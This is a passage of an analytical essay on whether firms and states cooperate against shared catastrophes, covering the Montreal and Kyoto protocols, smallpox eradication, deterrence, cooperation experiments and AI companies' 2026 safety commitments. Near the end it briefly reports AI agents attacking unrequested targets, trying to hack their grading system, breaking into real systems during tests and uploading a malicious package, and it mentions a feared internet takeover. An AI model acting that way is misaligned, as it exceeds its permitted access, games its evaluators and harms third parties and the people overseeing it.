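| Airlines | Crashes and reported near misses | The airline or manufacturer, after an investigation | Sue, ground aircraft, stop buying tickets |
| Responsible Care | Accidents, and emissions that few people followed | Each company, on its own assessment | Expel a member, which never happened |
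| Tankers | Frequent spills | The ship's owner | Charge for the damage, refuse entry to ports |
| Catch shares | Declining catches | A boat that exceeded its share | Fine it or withdraw its right to fish |
| Human extinction | Lesser accidents at most | Perhaps a known developer, perhaps nobody | Nothing |

Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can learn from the first case. Even with ordinary rare disasters, people stay uncertain for a long time about how often they happen. After an unbroken run of successes, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of successes. The world's airlines make 3 million flights in about four weeks, so four weeks without a particular kind of crash would be enough to show that it happens less than once in a million flights. To show that a meltdown happens less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's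 operation, the world's 400 or so reactors would have to run for about 70 years without one.

Smaller accidents can fill part of this gap if they have the same causes as the fatal one. Three Mile Island cost insurers only $71 million in claims and legal expenses, yet it transformed the nuclear industry. That counts against Tan's prediction that a warning shot will not stop a race by itself, though the nuclear companies were barely competing with each other. Most supplied electricity in their own territories, so they lost nothing by sharing safety lessons. Trout expects that an AI accident on that scale would damage every developer's reputation, which gives developers a similar reason to watch each other. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and each might hope that the public would blame only its rival.

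Some disasters are easier to trace to a culprit than others. Only a few companies can build the most powerful AI systems, so investigators would know where to start after a smaller disaster. With an engineered virus, they might never discover which laboratory it came from, or even that it came from one. People can ignore liability if they expect to stay anonymous or expect the disaster to leave no one alive to investigate it.

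Extinction would leave no survivors to respond to it, but a regulator can act beforehand, and the nuclear regulator did much of its work before anyone was hurt. An owner who neglects a pump worries less about a meltdown than about an inspector who might shut the plant next month at a cost of $22 million. A government could give an AI developer the same worry by suspending a product whenever its safeguards failed a test. That would turn a remote danger to everyone into an immediate loss for one company, but only for failures that inspectors knew to look for, which nuclear inspectors could learn from Three Mile Island.

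## Evidence from states: ozone, smallpox, climate, deterrence and experiments

No regulator can shut down a country as it can a reactor, so states that share a danger have to agree on how to reduce it. Each can refuse to join, or join and then cheat, but states have sometimes cooperated.

### Whose effort decides the result

Some shared dangers need much more cooperation than others. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by the way countries' efforts combine:

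| What decides the result | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Limiting climate change | Each country gains by leaving the work to others |
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Countries able to do it may wait for one another |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating polio | One country that can't or won't act undoes the work of the rest |

One successful mission to deflect an asteroid would protect everybody, so a country that expected to be hit would pay for it alone if it had to. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* points out that this kind of public good doesn't require international cooperation. Eradicating a disease, however, requires every country's help, because the disease can spread again from the last place that has it.

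That last country may have little reason to eliminate the disease. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* explains Barrett's point that the country considers only its own benefit, although its decision rids the whole world of the disease. Suppose elimination would cost the country $80 million and save it $50 million, while saving other countries $1 billion. The country won't act by itself, but any payment from the others between $30 million and $1 billion would leave both sides better off.

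Protection against a single danger can depend on both the best effort and the weakest. One careless laboratory can start a pandemic, and a vaccine invented by another can then protect everyone. Dangerous AI looks most like a weakest-effort problem, since one reckless developer could harm everybody however careful the others were.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise and damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) describes how American shoppers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays. European governments refused to do the same, partly to protect their chemical companies, and Europe overtook the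 United States as the main source of CFCs.

British scientists announced in 1985 that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, countries meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later to phase them out.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. It estimated that the United States would still gain $1,373 billion if it cut CFCs and no other country did. Those benefits would have covered the cost even if the estimate was 65 times too high. Sunstein therefore argues that the United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

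The United States also had a strong reason to get others to join. The agency expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 if there were no controls. If only the United States acted, the loss would still be 49 per cent, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing. With the treaty, it would be about 1 per cent.

These calculations changed the policy of the Reagan administration, which was sceptical of regulation. Its officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate until the president's economic advisers found that the value of the lives saved far exceeded the cost. Shulman and Thornley would like governments to accept this kind of argument for pandemics and AI.

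Some of the benefits, however, went to people born after 1987. The estimate covered deaths up to 2165, and the agency used a low discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, preventing a death a century later would have counted for less than 1 per cent as much as preventing one immediately. Sunstein accepts that the low rate may reflect some altruism, though only towards future Americans. Estimates also varied widely with the method. A global estimate, based on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060, put the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the agency's figure for the United States alone. That was still far more than the treaty's cost of $235 billion.

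### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs. In the 1970s it called the ozone theory speculative and fought regulation, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger. In 1986 it supported an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont said it was following the science. In a 1986 statement, it explained that it had earlier favoured waiting because scientists expected any damage to be gradual, which left time for research. That year its own scientists calculated that rising production would cause significant ozone loss. DuPont made its 1988 decision within a week of an expert panel's report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere.

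Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think profit mattered too. The American ban on CFC sprays had left DuPont with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but they would sell for five to ten times as much, and customers would not switch while CFCs were available. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes, which only a few large companies knew how to make. DuPont also feared that, without an international limit, Congress would impose stricter rules on American companies alone. Greenpeace's more hostile *Du Pont* claims that the company had always meant to control the market for replacements.

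Profit alone can't explain the timing, since DuPont had known about the substitutes for years and had stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s. The ozone hole made regulation likely, which made the substitutes worth developing. DuPont's motives matter less than the fact that a ban could make the safer product profitable. Customers put up little resistance because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's price. If the gas made up 1 per cent of the price, making it five times as expensive would raise the refrigerator's price by only 4 per cent.

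DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without any CFC-like chemical, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe still recommend looking for allies among companies that would gain from a safety rule, and call such alliances "the green and the greedy". An AI company whose systems were unusually easy to inspect might similarly welcome a rule requiring inspection.

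### Keeping other countries in

If some countries had stayed outside the treaty, factories could have moved there and kept making CFCs. DuPont itself warned of this. The treaty therefore restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. A country that stayed out lost more suppliers and customers each time another joined, which made joining more like a coordination game.

Poorer countries had done little to cause ozone depletion. Some also had less to gain from stopping it, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. The Montreal Protocol let them increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to cut it, and richer countries set up a fund to help them switch. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million, about 2 per cent of what the United States expected to spend on its own cuts.

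Every country eventually ratified the treaty, and Geographical reports that the world has phased out over 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The ozone hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's September bulletin (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes that hole's size to unusually strong polar winds, and says it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak levels.

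Industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). A loophole in the treaty allows these emissions. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

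### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut greenhouse gases as the Montreal Protocol had cut CFCs. Rich countries agreed to bring their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–12. The agreement set no limits for developing countries and no trade penalties for breaking it. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such treaty unless developing countries also made commitments, and the United States never ratified it.

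Sunstein explains the difference by comparing what American officials could expect from each treaty:

| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if everyone complies | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if only the United States acts | $1,373 billion | About zero |
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |

The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. By their estimates, the United States would lose from the treaty even if every other country complied, so better enforcement could not have prevented that loss.

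Some of the countries that joined gave up very little. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but its economy had collapsed and its emissions were already 30 per cent lower. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10 per cent since reunification, more than the 8 per cent cut it appeared to accept.

Sunstein doesn't endorse these estimates and argues only that officials believed something like them. Others thought climate change would be far more costly than Nordhaus and Boyer did. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison understates a more basic difference (Magraw 2008). CFCs came from a few products, while greenhouse gases come from a much wider range of activities, so controlling them requires many more changes.

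Sunstein also expected most members of the European Union to miss their targets, based on their 2003 emissions. In 2016 Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period had complied. They did so because their targets were modest, and the financial crisis and permits bought from abroad helped. But Canada had withdrawn, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

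Cheaper technology has since made some emissions cuts serve countries' own interests. The cost of solar power fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s, so many countries now build it to save money, much as refrigerator makers adopted new coolants once they were practical. AI resembles the ozone case because citizens of the leading countries would be among the victims of a disaster. It also resembles the climate case because slowing down could cost those countries far more than replacing CFCs did.

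### Smallpox

Smallpox was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries, when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but still had to vaccinate in case a traveller brought it back. The vaccine was expensive to deliver and sometimes caused serious harm.

The campaign cost about $300 million. International donors paid $98 million and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* puts the benefit at about $1,070 million a year worldwide, including $350 million that industrialized countries save on vaccination. At that rate of saving, the donors as a group recover their contribution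 every three and a half months. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its own every 26 days.

In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) estimates that the world gained more than $400 for every dollar spent. He argues that in theory free riding should not have been a problem, because rich countries gained enough to pay for those that couldn't afford the work. Yet the campaign struggled to raise money, and Barrett concludes that its success was not inevitable. Even a project with such high returns can run short of money when each donor hopes that another will pay, or when officials doubt that the plan will work. Officials had some reason for doubt, because earlier campaigns against other diseases had failed.

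The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led it. But the Soviet Union also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon, which became more dangerous as other countries stopped vaccinating.

Smallpox was also an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only people, its rash was easy to recognize, and one vaccination gave years of protection. By contrast, most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers can't find every outbreak by looking for sick people. Governments launched the polio campaign in 1988 and hoped to finish by 2000, but it is still going on.

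### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the clearest case of self-preservation restraining states. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, though the two superpowers were enemies for the next forty years. A leader who attacked a nuclear rival would expect retaliation that might kill him and destroy his country. He can avoid that retaliation by not attacking, so the threat affects his decision, unlike the shared catastrophe that cancels out of the decisions of Tan's racers.

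This works for deliberate attacks, but several of the closest calls began with mistakes. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own that it was a false alarm. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

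In a false alarm, the wish to survive can make nuclear war more likely, because a leader who believes that missiles are on their way may want to launch his own before he loses them. Governments have responded with hotlines and better warning systems, which serve both sides' interests. The absence of nuclear war so far doesn't show that the danger is small. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year since 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding it for all 77 years.

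### Experiments with a shared loss

Experiments with small sums of money let researchers vary the odds of a shared loss, which they can't do with the Cold War. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If a group's fund reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

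A group could reach the target if everyone paid €20. The results were:

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

Paying half your money to remove a 10 per cent risk of losing it is a bad bargain, so the failures at 10 per cent don't show that people ignore small risks. The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, because a player who expected the others to pay their share did best by paying too. Most of the groups that failed came close to the target, so their members had about €21 each left and only a 10 per cent chance of keeping it. On average that was worth about €2, a tenth of what they would have kept if everyone had paid €20. A few players who held back for too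 long may have caused their whole group to miss the target.

These players knew exactly how much they needed to collect. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know the target. In their game, each of ten players could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

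Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the contribution threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, most groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the last chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns, so she won't pay €1 for it. But the chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, buying a chip is in a player's own interest only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg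 confirmed in 2014 that groups often succeeded when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide.

This is bad news for AI and engineered pandemics, since nobody knows how much caution would be enough. It also suggests that better evidence about where the danger begins would help cooperation more than evidence about how terrible the disaster would be. But the ozone negotiators did not know the exact threshold either. They succeeded because each cut was worth making for the most influential country, whether or not that particular cut prevented a disaster.

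### Leaving something for later players

In both games, the people who paid were also the ones who stood to lose. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues changed this in 2013, using a version of Milinski's game with a 90 per cent risk. Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward for success came the next day, and four of eleven did when it came seven weeks later. None of eleven did when the reward went to planting trees, which would mainly benefit future generations.

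Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2014) recruited people online and put them into groups of five that each shared a pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group, and if it took more, later groups got nothing. Players gained nothing by leaving units for the strangers who would play after them.

About two-thirds of the players took 10 or less, but the rest usually took enough to empty the pool. Only 4 of 18 pools survived the first group. When all five players instead voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median amount, the pools nearly always survived.

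Voting helps even if it doesn't make anyone less selfish. If two-thirds of people would take 10 and a third would take 20, a group of five has only a 13 per cent chance of containing no one who takes 20, but a 79 per cent chance of containing a majority who would vote for 10. Voting worked even better than these odds suggest, probably because it reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

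Voting preserved the pools only when it bound all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could take as much as they liked. Kyoto had the same weakness, and no world government can impose a binding vote on states. Trade restrictions like Montreal's are a partial substitute because they make it costly to stay outside the treaty.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They found a clear effect in the original direction for 13, including Hauser's experiment on the benefit of voting.

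### How far the games carry over

Behaviour in such games is some evidence of how people behave outside them. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt studied shrimp fishers in Brazil and found that those who contributed more in a cooperation game also used traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape. But the fishers were individuals managing a resource they knew well, so the finding may not apply to heads of government, who act for millions of people and have advisers, allies and elections to think about.

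The real stakes are also far larger. Someone who would gamble with €20 might be much more careful with her life, so the games could make cooperation look harder than it is. But they could make it look easier too, because a player who withheld money gained only a few euros, while a state that won an AI race might expect lasting dominance. The researchers told players the odds and the rules, whereas governments argue about both, and some have an interest in disbelieving the warnings.

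For these reasons, the success of half of Milinski's groups when the risk of loss was 90 per cent is almost no guide to how likely states are to succeed. The differences between versions of a game are better evidence. Players did worse when they didn't know the threshold or when the benefits went to other people, and governments face the same incentives that were behind those failures.

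## Evidence from AI companies under commercial pressure

The students in Milinski's game could lose €40 at most. The heads of the leading AI companies have said that their products might kill everyone, themselves included, yet they went on building more powerful ones throughout 2026. The views described so far make different predictions about such a company:

| What mainly drives the company | While rivals keep going, it | Offered a joint slowdown that everyone can verify, it |
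|---|---|---|
| Its leaders' wish to survive | Slows down, even at a high cost | Accepts |
| Fear of falling behind | Keeps pace, and drops promises that would cost it its position | Accepts |
| Belief that the gamble is worth taking | Keeps pace | Refuses, or accepts only a short one |
| Profit, including the wish to avoid lawsuits | Prevents the failures it would have to pay for | Accepts if the rules cost its rivals more |

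Several decisions in 2026 are relevant to the middle column. The last column is harder to check because nobody has yet made the companies such an offer.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The policy included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

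Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

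Competition mattered too. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quoted a company statement that mentioned "heightened competition".

The race models predict this. The promise required little sacrifice in 2023, when the dangerous levels seemed far off, just as signing the Windfall Clause early would. Anthropic withdrew the promise as those levels came closer. But the difficulty with the tests was also real. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, most groups stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger began, and Anthropic says its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies to act.

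The old policy did some good while Anthropic could follow it without losing its competitive position. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. They have good reason to doubt promises that a company could keep only by losing its position, but not to dismiss every commitment.

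The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In November, less than nine months after the change, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The old policy left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined, so it is unclear whether that policy would have required a pause then.

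### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signatories probably own shares that would gain value more slowly if development were paced. But the letter doesn't commit their employers to anything, so the companies lose nothing if rivals refuse to cooperate.

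In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the breach at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

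His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic would not have to give anything up for the later steps until others agreed.

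Companies that let evaluators examine them risk embarrassment. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Evaluators could also provide the verification that Abraham and colleagues think would let rivals trust each other. But Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports doubts about whether such groups are independent enough, since some have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

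On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI gives up nothing unless its rivals agree to the proposal. It suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A measurable limit would remove some of the uncertainty that defeated Barrett and Dannenberg's players. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit and improve its model through other kinds of training.

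The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September, has gone further towards putting its terms into practice. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before the standards are settled. Weil's objection to auditors whom developers choose and pay applies here too. A company that keeps the commitment loses little even if a rival breaks it, because an audit costs far less than a delay.

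### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's most costly step was to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described the delay, already under way, and proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The company planned to use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. It would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

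*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.

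A six-week delay is a sacrifice if rivals keep going. Amodei says the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, so a six-week delay would put it behind. Rivals showed little sign of waiting. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

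Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he says the new promise amounts to slowing down to 85 km/h.

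Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even 12 weeks is an overestimate, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

| Step | Cost to the company if rivals do nothing |
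|---|---|
| The old pledge to pause | Possibly its whole lead, so Anthropic dropped it |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Some secrecy, and the risk of embarrassing findings |
| Amodei's call for joint limits, September | Nothing |
| Six-week delay, November | Up to six weeks of its lead |
| 14-day wait, November | Less than two weeks for each new model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Nothing |
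| Outside auditors, December | Fees and staff time |

The delay counts against the strongest form of the competition argument, in which no company gives up any competitive advantage unless its rivals do too, but it doesn't refute the milder forms. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Anthropic to be winning the race. A company six months behind might not have delayed.

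### Why companies warn about their own products

Some critics think that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all three explanations are false, because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

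Alexander also shows that Amodei held these views long before he had a company to promote. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017 he warned of an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety. Other people have risked money over the same fears. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

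This is strong evidence that the alarm is sincere, but sincere people can still put winning first. Alexander retells a New Yorker story about an adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. The adviser suggested that laboratories form a coalition to prevent a race, and recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman helped propose OpenAI's shared limits.

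David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gives a less charitable explanation. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* reports his response to the September essay. He welcomed a voluntary slowdown but told the companies to stop pretending they needed exemptions from competition law or an approval process that overrides product liability. He has called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself, often from new competitors.

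This charge gets some support from a draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thinks it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the company's ideas on pacing were too new.

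By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set minimum rules and let states go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company trying to escape strict rules would be unlikely to ask for this. Anthropic could still benefit from a law that slowed every company while it was ahead. An audit costing $20 million a year would also be trivial for Anthropic and ruinous for a small start-up, though a start-up that can't afford the audit can't afford to train a frontier model either.

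Fear of liability could also lead a company to issue warnings. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks, and an official approval process might protect it in court, as Sacks suspects. But this motive explains a paragraph in a securities filing better than a 4,000-word essay. American courts can award punitive damages for recklessness, and future plaintiffs could use a chief executive's written warning that his product might cause a catastrophe as evidence that he knew of the risk.

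The harshest critics accept that the leaders are afraid but object that they race anyway. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pledge, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that a company that builds a dangerous technology because it can't stop the race has a duty to do everything in its power to change those circumstances.

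Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy by arguing that a careful company at the front makes its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies after 2023 is some evidence for his argument. He admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic leads and that leading also speeds up the field, but he doesn't show that the effect on rivals' caution is larger than the effect on the field's speed.

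### What would distinguish the motives

A frightened executive can also want to win and to avoid lawsuits, but these motives would lead to different choices in several situations that may soon arise.

The first may come in January. If a rival has just released a better model and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own security, extending the delay would be much better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices for safety than the first six weeks were. If it started training with its goals unmet, the more likely explanation would be fear of falling behind.

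How AI companies respond to new laws is a test of regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection from competitors would support licences that are expensive for newcomers and oppose duties that apply only to the largest developers. One that mainly feared disaster would accept those duties even if they slowed it more than its rivals. The leaked draft matters because what a company tells legislators in private is better evidence than what it publishes.

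A company worried mainly about lawsuits would ask for immunity in return for passing an official test. Congress could check for this motive by proposing mandatory testing that leaves liability unchanged and seeing which companies still support it.

Somebody would still have to offer a company a joint slowdown to learn whether it feels trapped or thinks the gamble is worthwhile. Amodei has said that stopping or pausing AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because the benefits are so great. If everyone stopped and could prove it, that would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not the loss of benefits, so he might still refuse a long pause and accept a slower pace.

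### What safety failures have cost

Other companies' models, like OpenAI's agents, attacked real systems during tests in 2026. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

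Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case and that the economic damage was minimal, but the incidents also led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

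None of this kept investors away. On 18 November, the day of the critical statement, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had proposed. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $81.3 billion, the largest initial sum in any share offering. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offering price the next day, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows.

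The price might have been even higher without the break-ins and the inquiry, but the amounts at stake were probably too small for investors to care much. A loss as large as Boeing's $20 billion would be a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's value at the offering price. If investors saw a one-in-ten chance of such a loss, that risk would lower the value of the shares by about 0.1 per cent.

There is also little reason to expect customers to leave over these incidents, because the victims were other companies and users of a public library. A business that uses Claude to write reports lost nothing. Trout expects market pressure to have the least effect in such cases.

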